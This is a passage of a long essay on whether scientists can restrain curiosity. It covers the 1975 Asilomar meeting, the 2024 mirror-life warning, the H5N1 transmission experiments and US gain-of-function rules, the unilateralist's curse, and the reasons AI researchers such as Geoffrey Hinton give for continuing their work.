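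This approach suited recombinant DNA but not the hydrogen bomb. Biologists could make small amounts of recombinant DNA behind barriers and gradually learn how dangerous it was, while nobody could test the Super on a small scale. Within a few years, experience convinced scientists that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed the rules. Legislators proposed various laws in the meantime but passed none. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes a 1981 documentary history by Watson and John Tooze, which began with the calls for a moratorium and ended "almost eight years later in a worldwide boom industry".

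Watson came to regret supporting the moratorium, and even Berg was unsure about it. In March 1977, Berg told a television interviewer that it had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would do if he faced the decision again, according to Distillations. The pause was not a mistake just because later evidence pointed to safety, since nobody had that evidence in 1974 and waiting seven months for a plan did little harm. But the episode did not severely test the scientists' caution, because they never had to give up an exciting line of research that had turned out to be dangerous.

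### What the meeting left out

Critics have long complained that the organisers of Asilomar defined the problem too narrowly. In his opening remarks, the biologist David Baltimore ruled out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist whose lectures had influenced Mertz, but did not invite him after he proposed talking about eugenics and who should control research. Robert Sinsheimer, another molecular biologist, objected that same year that the participants had not explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications, as Inf'OGM (2025) reports.

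Because the participants left out military uses, they overlooked a state rival. The Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret biological weapons programme, and according to Cobb, the affable Soviet delegates at Asilomar were involved in it. The Americans did not know about the programme, so nobody at the meeting could argue, as Lawrence and Alvarez had in 1949, that America must hurry because the Soviets might be ahead. If they had known, the moratorium might have been much harder to defend.

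Most participants also did not know that Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, four months after the two had signed the letter. Berg was horrified to learn of it a few weeks before Asilomar. That February, Stanford's biochemists discussed how it would look to seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow", and whether the university should drop the application. Stanford kept it. Cobb thinks that if the participants had known, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich quickly. Cohen later defended the patent by saying that Stanford would require companies using the technique to follow the NIH rules.

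Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. Early in 1977, during a race to clone the insulin gene, Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at Boyer's university, used, apparently by mistake, carrier DNA that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. His team discovered the breach of NIH rules on 4 February and kept working with the results for a time before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

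Genentech legally avoided the guidelines by paying chemists to make an artificial gene. The guidelines were aimed at unknown fragments of natural DNA and did not cover artificial genes. Yi sees little evidence that anyone was effectively regulating the technology in this period. That seems slightly harsh, because an artificial gene contains no unknown fragments, so the guidelines had pushed an impatient company towards a safer method. But they had not slowed the company much, and it announced its first human hormone in December 1977.

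### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. One night about 75 of them gathered on the beach and threw sand into a pit to symbolically bury the 1975 meeting there, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Unlike the 1975 meeting, the new one included critics of biotechnology, social scientists and members of Indigenous groups.

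Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public that it had been reasonable in 1975 for experts to deal with the danger themselves, because so few people did such work. Now that the tools are cheap and widespread, he no longer thinks researchers alone should decide. Hurlbut (2025) is more critical, arguing in *Taking responsibility* that self-governance may preserve scientists' autonomy for a while but has eventually made the public distrust them.

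Cobb, who attended, noticed that the new meeting also had gaps. Few people criticised the biotechnology industry directly. Participants did not debate editing human embryos, and there was little debate about making viruses more dangerous in order to study them, although such experiments on bird flu had led to another moratorium. He concluded that no technology is inevitable, and that people should argue about a technology before anyone can sell it. By then some of the participants were trying to have that argument about mirror life.

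### Cells made of mirror-image molecules

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost exclusively one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make many of the opposite forms, and a cell built wholly from them should in theory work as well as an ordinary one. Evolution could not produce such a cell, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once. Nobody has built one, and the scientists who issued the 2024 warning think doing so will take at least a decade.

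*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) says that researchers began working towards mirror organisms out of "curiosity and plausible applications". Kate Adamala, of the University of Minnesota, and John Glass, of the J. Craig Venter Institute, were among them from about 2018. They hoped to learn about life by rebuilding it, and to make drugs that the body would not quickly break down. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave several million dollars to a group that wanted to "design, construct and safely deploy" mirror cells. Chinese and European funders backed related work (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*).

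Enthusiasts had thought mirror life would be unusually safe. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis suggested in a book that it would be a self-contained system with no effect on ordinary life. Later fears were about this same separation from ordinary life. Living things mostly recognise one another by the shapes of their molecules, and mirror-image shapes may not match, just as a left hand does not fit a right-hand glove, so an ordinary organism might be unable to fight a mirror bacterium.

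Bacteria often enter the body through tiny breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally clears them away. It might fail to detect mirror bacteria, or be unable to digest them. In the wild, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce inside mirror ones, and many larger predators might be unable to eat them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble using much of the food around them, but they could use some nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. Cooper and Sweere (2026) explain in *Microbial Primer* that a population's growth depends on deaths as well as births, so even bacteria that reproduce slowly will spread if almost nothing kills them. They think removing the bacteria afterwards would be like removing ink dropped in water.

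### The warning of December 2024

The 38 scientists who published the warning in *Science* included Adamala, Glass and Church. Most had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk. After analysing the risk in a separate technical report of about 300 pages, they could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They did not want new restrictions on most research into individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

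The scientists who warned about mirror life rejected the graded containment that had worked for recombinant DNA. Designers could make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but someone else could remove that safeguard. Accidents also happen even in the most secure laboratories, and a single escape might be irreversible.

In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass say they support as few limits on intellectual curiosity as possible but made an exception for mirror bacteria. "Curiosity is not a good enough reason," they write, to make something so dangerous. They dropped a project they were excited about after studying what it might do, whereas Oppenheimer dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb in 1951 after seeing an elegant design. Adamala and Glass were also much further from success and had no working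 design to give up.

Scientists pointed out in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, and said that people should think carefully before making them. It took a long time for anyone to act on this concern. The warning did not discourage researchers or their funders, and the American grant came 27 years after it.

### How much scientists can learn without building one

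Some of the evidence comes from mirror molecules, which chemists have studied for decades and can use to test immune responses. Cooper and Sweere also compare a mirror infection to two inherited disorders that each disable part of the immune system. At least 40 per cent of patients with these disorders die despite aggressive treatment, and a mirror bacterium would probably evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables. The comparison is imperfect because some immune defences do not depend on handedness and might partly compensate. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, has used computer simulations to estimate that few existing antibiotics would work.

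None of this could settle how a complete mirror bacterium would behave in a forest or a human body. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* points out that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. Bradbury would probably have said that someone, someday, would have to find out. Cooper and Sweere think direct experiments are best avoided, so the remaining questions should stay unanswered. The General Advisory Committee wanted something similar for the Super. The biologists have an easier case, because they can investigate much of the danger safely and no government is demanding the result.

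### From a warning to a policy

The response was quick for a scientific debate. After the Asilomar anniversary, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the original 38 wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Meetings followed in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. Another took place in Singapore on 28 September 2026, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни* on the news site KZ24.

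Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, called for international safeguards to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

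These recommendations are not binding. In February 2026, Ireland found no sign of a formal moratorium even on direct attempts to create mirror life. In July, Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (2026) that governments had not yet set out any policy. RAND, an American research institute, warns that some scientists may go ahead anyway. It advises the United States to work with China in particular, since an agreement among allies alone might provoke a race (Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*). In the autumn, RBC-Ukraine reported in *Дзеркальне життя* that mirror organisms had appeared in American government documents on dangerous research, and that the White House might be preparing restrictions.

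### Scientists who find the risk overstated

Scientists agree less about mirror life than Glass suggested in 2025, when he said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating it is a very bad idea (quoted in BBC Science Focus). Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China, considers mirror organisms far beyond present science. His group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and even a simple bacterium has hundreds or thousands of different components. Zhu (2025) also notes that some of the sugars on the surfaces of ordinary bacteria vary in handedness, so the immune system might respond to a mirror bacterium more strongly than tests on single molecules suggest.

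Zhu supports preventing dangerous organisms but thinks it is too early to restrict basic research. He would wait until someone assembles an ordinary living cell from its parts before writing the necessary rules. He expects this to leave plenty of time, because a mirror cell would be much harder to make. RAND's researchers distrust this kind of plan because they see few reliable warning signs. The disagreement is mostly about how much time would pass between the first assembled ordinary cell and the first mirror cell. If chemists keep making larger mirror components in the meantime, as Zhu's own laboratory is doing, that time could be shorter than he expects.

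Japanese scientists discussed mirror life at two symposia, the first in September 2025. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki et al., 2026) reports that most participants at the first saw no problem with creating mirror cells that people could control, such as fragile ones confined to a laboratory. Yoshihiro Shimizu, who developed a widely used system for making proteins outside cells, said he had regarded mirror life as one of the goals of his field. In an unusually open appeal to curiosity, he argued that unpredictability is at the core of science and part of its fascination, and that the research should proceed if containment could guarantee safety. His account of his field's goals also suggests that the claim in Think Global Health, that no scientist was known to hold mirror life as a long-term goal, depended on whom its authors had asked.

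Chikara Furusawa, who studies how microbes evolve, gave a more technical reason for doubt. Mirror bacteria could not exchange genes with ordinary ones, so he expected them to adapt slowly, and he thought the global threat might be relatively low. Cooper and Sweere reply in effect that mirror bacteria would still mutate at the usual rate and could exchange genes among themselves. Neither side can be sure, but the possible harm is so much greater than the likely benefit that even a chance the pessimists are right is reason enough not to build the organism.

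### Whether curiosity had weak allies

Conditions favoured restraint in both cases. Few laboratories could do the work, and the scientists involved did not think they were racing a hostile state. They could also debate the danger before anyone had made what they feared. Soon after 1974, though, companies wanted recombinant DNA for making drugs, which added a strong commercial motive to curiosity. Researchers then competed hard, and some grew careless about the rules. The scientists at Asilomar had also never wanted to give the subject up, so their pause is good evidence that curious people can postpone research but little evidence about whether they can abandon it.

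Mirror life is better evidence, since Adamala, Glass and others voluntarily gave up a goal they had been working towards, with no date for going back to it. But there was hardly any reason besides curiosity to build a mirror cell. Drug companies want mirror molecules, which chemists can make without one, and Adamala can still explore many of the same scientific questions by building ordinary synthetic cells. Participants at the first Japanese symposium noticed how unusual it was for scientists themselves to ask for limits, since researchers had pressed governments to let them proceed with genetic modification. Neither the public nor any government was likely to argue for research that the scientists themselves wanted to limit.

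Scientists already find restraint harder with the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. It would not be alive, and Zhu thinks it would greatly speed up the search for new drugs. But it could also bring mirror life closer, and WHO (2026) notes that some scientists think nobody should build one. At the Japanese meeting, most researchers resisted limits of this kind when those limits might rule out their own work. Zhu's group has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016, and in September 2025 he wrote that the group was still years from succeeding.

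## The bird flu transmission experiments

The argument over the bird flu experiments began after they had been done, whereas biologists began arguing about mirror cells before anyone had made one. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told an influenza conference in Malta that his team had made a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, the animals researchers use most to study human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had separately reached a similar result. The US government had funded both studies, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

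In the early 2000s H5N1 killed more than 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Both groups asked whether the virus could become transmissible between mammals, and found that it could, including through the air.

### Why the virologists wanted to know

The main practical reason for the experiments was surveillance, as *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains. If researchers knew the genetic signs that a bird flu virus was becoming transmissible between mammals, health officials could look for those signs in wild viruses. Supporters also hoped the work would help with vaccines and treatments.

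They also wanted to know whether nature could produce such a virus. H5N1 had been infecting people for years without causing a pandemic, and some experts doubted that it ever would. Every change in Fouchier's virus already existed in some natural strain, though no natural strain had them all. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that this could mean H5N1 was already evolving the ability to spread between mammals.

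A virologist might ask this question out of pure curiosity, but a health minister would want the answer too, so it is hard to tell how much curiosity mattered. Fouchier called his experiment "stupid" when he announced it and described the result as "very bad news", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. He also said the virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He understood the danger by then, but these remarks don't explain why he started the experiment.

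As with the Super, the only convincing way to show that a transmissible virus was possible was to make one. A failed attempt would not have proved it impossible. But while a bomb test settles whether the bomb works, the ferret experiments only partly answered the most important question, which was whether the virus could spread between people. Ferrets are an imperfect substitute for people, on whom nobody could ethically test the virus. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that scientists soon disagreed about what the two groups had demonstrated.

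The bird flu studies also faced much smaller practical obstacles than the hydrogen bomb did, since each needed only one skilled team, a secure laboratory and a grant.

### The advice on publication

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The editors consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on biological research that people might misuse. The board had proposed a system for overseeing such research in June 2007, but in late 2011 it was still waiting for an official response. It therefore examined these two studies only after the researchers had made the viruses.

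In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main fear was that somebody might use the results to make a weapon. It worried less, at least at first, about accidents in other laboratories that tried to repeat the work. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* describes the intervention as unprecedented for research that a public funder had already approved.

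The biosecurity board's advice came too late to hide the most important finding, that the experiment had worked. Fouchier had already announced this in Malta, so other virologists knew it was possible. The General Advisory Committee had hoped in 1949 to prevent the same kind of discovery about the hydrogen bomb, but the biosecurity board could recommend withholding only the instructions for repeating the experiment.

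The board reversed itself at the end of March 2012, after both groups had revised their papers. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. By then Fouchier had explained that the ferrets infected with his virus through the air had not died. Finding a way to give the details only to approved scientists had also proved difficult. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

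The new information was a reasonable ground for changing the advice, though a third of the members who voted on Fouchier's paper still opposed publishing it. The information mattered less to the risk of an accident, since the viruses were in the freezer whether or not the research was published.

### A year's pause

In January 2012, while the papers were still unpublished, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day moratorium. They would do no experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and none with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. Unlike the biologists who had called for the 1974 pause, they said their research was safe and important. They stopped because of what they called an "intense public debate", and wanted time to find solutions.

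The 60-day moratorium lasted a year. After most of that time had passed, three leading flu researchers called for the work to resume, arguing that some countries had met the conditions for it and others nearly had. In January 2013 the original signatories and one more scientist declared the moratorium over, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

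The pause shows that scientists could stop work they believed in when enough people objected. But they also decided when to start again, and their critics had not changed their minds. Ehrlich (2014), a retired American judge, found in the commentary *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

### Whether the knowledge was worth the risk

On 30 December 2011, three senior officials of the NIH, which had funded the studies, defended them in the Washington Post as a risk worth taking. One of them, Anthony Fauci, directed the NIH's institute for infectious diseases. He argued in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature than in a laboratory, and that the need to stay ahead of that threat justified experiments that might look risky.

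Even if Fauci was right about where a pandemic was more likely to start, it does not follow that the experiments were worth doing. An experiment adds its own risk to the natural one. To be worth doing, it has to reduce the harm from natural pandemics by more than the harm it might cause.

Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against this research for years, doubts that it reduced the natural risk. In *The Fauci factor* (Wain-Hobson, 2026), he complains that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits before the controversy began. He also points out that the next pandemic came from a coronavirus, and that virologists have never predicted a pandemic. This is a fair objection to claims that the experiments could forecast pandemics, but the narrower claim was that they would help officials recognise a dangerous H5N1 strain. American health officials did draw on the two studies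 when they listed genetic changes to look for, though it is much harder to show that the list has prevented any illness.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, became the best-known critic. In 2014 he and Alison Galvani of Yale estimated the chance of an accident from the record of American high-security laboratories, which had about two infections among staff for every 1,000 laboratory-years. If ten laboratories worked for ten years, that would be 100 laboratory-years. The chance of at least one infection would be

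1 − (1 − 0.002)^100,

or about 18 per cent. They thought an infected worker had at least a 10 per cent chance of starting a wide outbreak, which makes the overall risk nearly 2 per cent. If the resulting pandemic killed ten million people, the average cost of the research programme would be nearly 200,000 lives.

Fouchier replied in 2015 that figures for ordinary laboratories did not apply to his. His staff worked under stricter containment and had been vaccinated, and he calculated that his research would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. He was right that an average can mislead, but his own figure is not believable. He reached it by multiplying together the protection each safeguard was supposed to give. That is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and one careless or dishonest worker could defeat several at once.

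Lipsitch and Galvani also argued that researchers could learn much of the same information more safely. They could study parts of the virus that cannot infect anyone, or compare natural strains that had infected people with strains that had not. They could also work on vaccines that protect against many kinds of flu, which would be useful whichever strain came next. Defenders of the experiments answered that the parts of a virus may behave differently together, so researchers had to test a complete virus to find out whether it would spread. That is probably true, but it supports the experiments only if health officials needed a definite answer. Most precautions against H5N1, such as vaccines and poultry monitoring, made sense even if the virus only might become transmissible.

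### American rules from 2014 to 2026

People now call such studies gain-of-function research, because they give an organism new or stronger abilities. In October 2014, after several accidents in its own laboratories, the US government stopped funding work that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. In one accident, a federal laboratory had shipped a mild flu sample contaminated with H5N1. The pause lasted until December 2017, when it was replaced by a system in which a panel reviewed projects likely to create a more dangerous germ that could cause a pandemic, before the government decided whether to fund them.

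In May 2024 the White House announced broader rules, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* attributes them to the COVID-19 pandemic and concern about American-funded research on bat viruses in Wuhan. On 5 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a stricter policy. The deadlines passed without a new policy, and critics of the research told Reason (2025) that they feared the administration would never produce meaningful restrictions.

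The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for research that is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful or more transmissible, changing which species it can infect, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and reviving an extinct germ. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, the goal that Adamala and Glass gave up, so the government will no longer fund it.

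If a project only might produce one of these outcomes, a single independent body has to review it before an agency can fund it. The reviewers check that the researchers' plans will keep the work out of the prohibited category. Scientists who fail to report a prohibited result can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Purely computational research is mostly exempt, including the design of new organisms on a computer. However, Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of officials will monitor how AI affects the field.

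The director of the NIH called the new US policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, believes it would rule out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. That seems right, since both groups made a virus more transmissible. But the policy also tells officials to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm to society, and the two sides have disagreed about that balance since 2011.

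SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying the results could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology fears that the broad definitions will hinder the response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

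The rules were still incomplete in late 2026. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance in one passage and 180 days in another, so the deadline is either mid-November or mid-January. The NIH is working to the earlier date. Projects it has identified as potentially dangerous remain paused until its requirements are ready, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Harvard Medical School's list of policy changes for its researchers, which includes notices up to 16 November, still describes those projects as paused.

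### The unilateralist's curse

Two groups had independently made transmissible H5N1, and others could have tried. When several groups can each act alone, a harmful project may go ahead even if nearly all of them correctly judge it to be harmful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They adapted the idea from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the object's value.

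Suppose that a project would do more harm than good, and that each of *n* groups could carry it out alone. All of them want to do what is best, but each has a probability *p* of wrongly concluding that the project is worthwhile. The chance that one group holds back is 1 − *p*. If the groups judge independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one proceeds is

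1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 20 groups each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. With five groups it is about 23 per cent, and with one it is 5 per cent. Nobody has to be reckless or selfish for this to happen. The outcome depends on the most optimistic group, and a larger field is likely to contain a more optimistic one.

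Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The groups can share their evidence. Each can also ask what it should believe if it is the only one in favour, and demand a stronger case before acting. Or they can all accept a majority vote, a policy the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Bostrom and colleagues cite the moratorium before Asilomar as one example of scientists agreeing to decide together.

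*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that sufficiently rational agents would allow for the unilateralist's curse, so people are wrong to think it affects any set of agents. Bostrom and colleagues largely agree, but they doubt that real people can do the necessary reasoning. That reasoning is especially hard for a researcher who has spent years on a project.

A harder objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom and colleagues' admission that their advice might have done harm in the past, for example by discouraging whistleblowers. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that the curse may once have usefully corrected scholars' excessive deference, but that modern science rewards originality and being first. This reply is stronger for experiments that could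 start a pandemic than for science in general, because nobody can undo a pandemic.

### When the model fits

The model fits best when any one of many people can bring about the outcome alone, as when several people know a secret and any of them could publish it. Bostrom and colleagues write that until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Then staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy was bad for democracy. The bird flu experiments have also fit the model better since 2012, because the published papers made them easier for other laboratories to repeat.

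It fits the original experiments less well, because the groups' judgements were not independent. Fouchier and Kawaoka worked in the same field and had the same funder, and their colleagues had heard the same arguments for the research. Shared errors greatly change the result. If a persuasive but mistaken argument circulates in one case out of ten, and each group then has an even chance of believing it, each group still has a 5 per cent chance of error overall. But the chance that at least one of 20 groups proceeds is now only about 10 per cent, because nobody is misled in the other nine cases.

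This is less comforting than it sounds, because when the mistaken argument does circulate, about half of the groups will believe it, and their agreement will look like evidence that they are right. A vote among the groups might not help. It would be better to ask people outside the field.

Groups also react to one another, which the formula does not account for. A laboratory that expects a rival to publish first may start an experiment it would otherwise have skipped, so one optimistic group can lead several others to run experiments too. The moratorium had the opposite effect because the 39 researchers who signed it decided together.

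The groups also could not really act alone in 2011, because both relied on American funding and a refusal from the NIH would probably have stopped or delayed them. The hydrogen bomb fit the model even less well, because an advocate as persistent as Teller still could not build one without a government.

The 2026 policy uses this dependence on funding, but it covers only federal money. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that leaving the decision to national laws can recreate the unilateralist's curse among countries, since the country most in favour of a project is the most likely to allow it. Fouchier's laboratory is in Rotterdam, and a European funder could still pay for his next experiment.

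## Why AI researchers say they keep going

In 2015 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave the keynote talk at a meeting on AI at the Royal Society in London. He worked for Google and had spent decades developing neural networks, computer systems that learn from examples and are loosely modelled on brain cells. As the meeting wound down, he talked to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written a book warning that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, might wipe out humanity. Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

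Khatchadourian (2015) reported the exchange in his New Yorker article *The Doomsday Invention* and likened Hinton's answer to Oppenheimer's "technically sweet". But Oppenheimer was describing an existing design, while Hinton was looking forward to future discoveries, which is closer to plain curiosity. Hinton's answer is fairly good evidence of his motive because he set aside more respectable reasons, as Teller had when he told Szilard that the problems interested him.

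It is harder to say how much caution this curiosity had to overcome. In the same conversation, Hinton said that AI would arrive "no sooner than 2070", when he would have been over 120. He already saw the danger that worries him now, telling Khatchadourian minutes later that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he could reasonably think that other people would have half a century to deal with the danger.

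### Hinton's changing explanations

Hinton's earlier career is better evidence than the remark. He worked for decades on neural networks, an obscure subject that hardly anyone thought would succeed, according to WNYC Studios' 2023 radio programme *Geoffrey Hinton*. Neither money nor prestige explains that choice well. He wanted to know how the brain works, and he still says AI gives people "enormous insight into the kinds of machines we are". Small networks answered part of his question by learning to read handwritten digits, but only much larger ones did anything that looked like reasoning, so this kind of curiosity was always likely to lead towards more powerful systems. Google bought his company for $44 million in 2013, so his career fits the modest claim that curiosity keeps an idea available until a sponsor wants it.

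When people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer. The New York Times reported in May 2023, when he left Google, that he no longer did. He had recently concluded that digital systems might already be as intelligent as people, and that they could share what they learned far more efficiently. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he instead said, "I console myself with the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it ..."

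This excuse answers the charge that Hinton did harm, but it can't explain why he did the work. Someone who believes a discovery will happen anyway is free to do something else. The excuse is weakest for the early part of his career, because one persistent person makes more difference in a field that most people have abandoned. It is much stronger for the years after 2010, when, as Khatchadourian explains, large data sets and cheap video-game processors were making neural networks work very well without any deep new theory. Other researchers would surely have noticed. Without Hinton the technology might have come some years later, which would matter if the people trying to make it safe needed the time.

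Hinton gave a fuller defence in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*. He said working on AI had been "a wise decision at the time" because, until very recently, the benefits had looked great and certain while the risks looked distant and uncertain. This fits what he told Bostrom about dates, but fits less well with his expectation that governments would use AI to terrorise people. He called his reasons for leaving Google complicated. He wanted to speak freely about the dangers, but he was also 75 and finding technical work harder.

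In 2023 Hinton thought it reasonable to say that people would be better off without AI, as they might have been without fossil fuels. He did not expect anyone to stop developing it, because he thought it was too useful in medicine and too valuable to rival nations. He was also sure that China would not pause if the West did.

By 2026 he was more willing to say that people should stop, at least for a time. In January he told the BBC that it made him "very sad" that he had devoted his life to something so dangerous and that people weren't taking the danger seriously. The Indian Express' *'They will wipe us out'* reports that he also said others would have developed AI without him and that he would make the same decisions again. In a documentary that TheWrap (2026) reviewed in June, he suggested that the wisest decision in 1946 might have been not to develop hydrogen bombs. That is hard to reconcile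 with his excuse that AI would have been developed without him, since Teller could have said the same about the hydrogen bomb. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports that by November he was saying "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it", and that it would be foolish to continue before people understood how to live with such systems.

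Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, objected that the figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton answered in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Huang is right that no calculation produces such a number, but that is no reason to think the risk is small. The bus is a fair comparison for the public, though it leaves out AI's possible benefits. For researchers who give similar odds, it raises Bostrom's question again, because they are helping to build AI.

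### "A nice house and car"

At a party in 2023, Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has worked on AI, spoke with a senior person at a well-known AI start-up who volunteered that humanity had about a 50 per cent chance of extinction from AI. Nielsen asked why they worked there, and they answered that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car".

Nielsen told the story that August to an audience that included many AI researchers, before a private screening of the film *Oppenheimer*. He had worked at Los Alamos in the late 1990s, though not on weapons, and had got to know one of the hydrogen bomb's early pioneers. *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (Nielsen, 2023) describes the exchange as an unusually stark version of a conversation he had had several times. Among people who feared AI and still worked on it, he found some who had thought their reasons through, but all too often the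 reasons seemed self-serving or self-deceiving. He had also met many researchers who sincerely considered safety a minor problem, and their decision to carry on needs no special explanation.

One unnamed person's remark at a party is weak evidence, and it may have been a bleak joke. It is still useful because the person gave no sign of curiosity. Someone who knew only that this person worked on AI despite expecting disaster might easily have assumed that curiosity was the motive, as with Hinton.

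Nielsen also warned against explaining a choice with reasons people came up with afterwards. People now defend the atomic bomb project by saying that it ended the war sooner, that nuclear weapons have since kept the peace, or that somebody was bound to build the bomb. He thinks these arguments played little or no part in most participants' early thinking. Hinton's "normal excuse" may also have come afterwards, since he began using it prominently once the danger looked close. Nielsen said he was not yet confident which choices to recommend.

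### Researchers who refused

After Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel prize in physics, the mathematician Y Cooper, who studies how neural networks work, answered him more directly in Scientific American. Cooper had begun to worry about where the work might lead, and a colleague suggested talking to Robbert Dijkgraaf, then director of the institute in Princeton that Oppenheimer once ran. Dijkgraaf recommended Oppenheimer's life as a guide. Cooper read three biographies of Oppenheimer and was sure only of not wanting a life like his.

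Cooper replies that the "technically sweet" remark is not universally true. Meitner refused to work on the bomb, and Rotblat left Los Alamos when Germany was no longer in the race to build one. These cases refute Oppenheimer's 1945 claim that a scientist "cannot stop such a thing", but not the weaker claim that enough scientists will carry on, as they did at Los Alamos.

Cooper also names people in AI who refused. Ed Newton-Rex resigned in 2023 as head of a music-generation team at Stability AI, which insisted on training its models on copyrighted work without paying for it. Suchir Balaji, a researcher at OpenAI, left in 2024 over similar concerns. At Google in 2018, Meredith Whittaker spoke for workers who opposed Project Maven, a Defense Department contract for AI to help drones with targeting and surveillance. Google eventually dropped the contract under pressure from staff.

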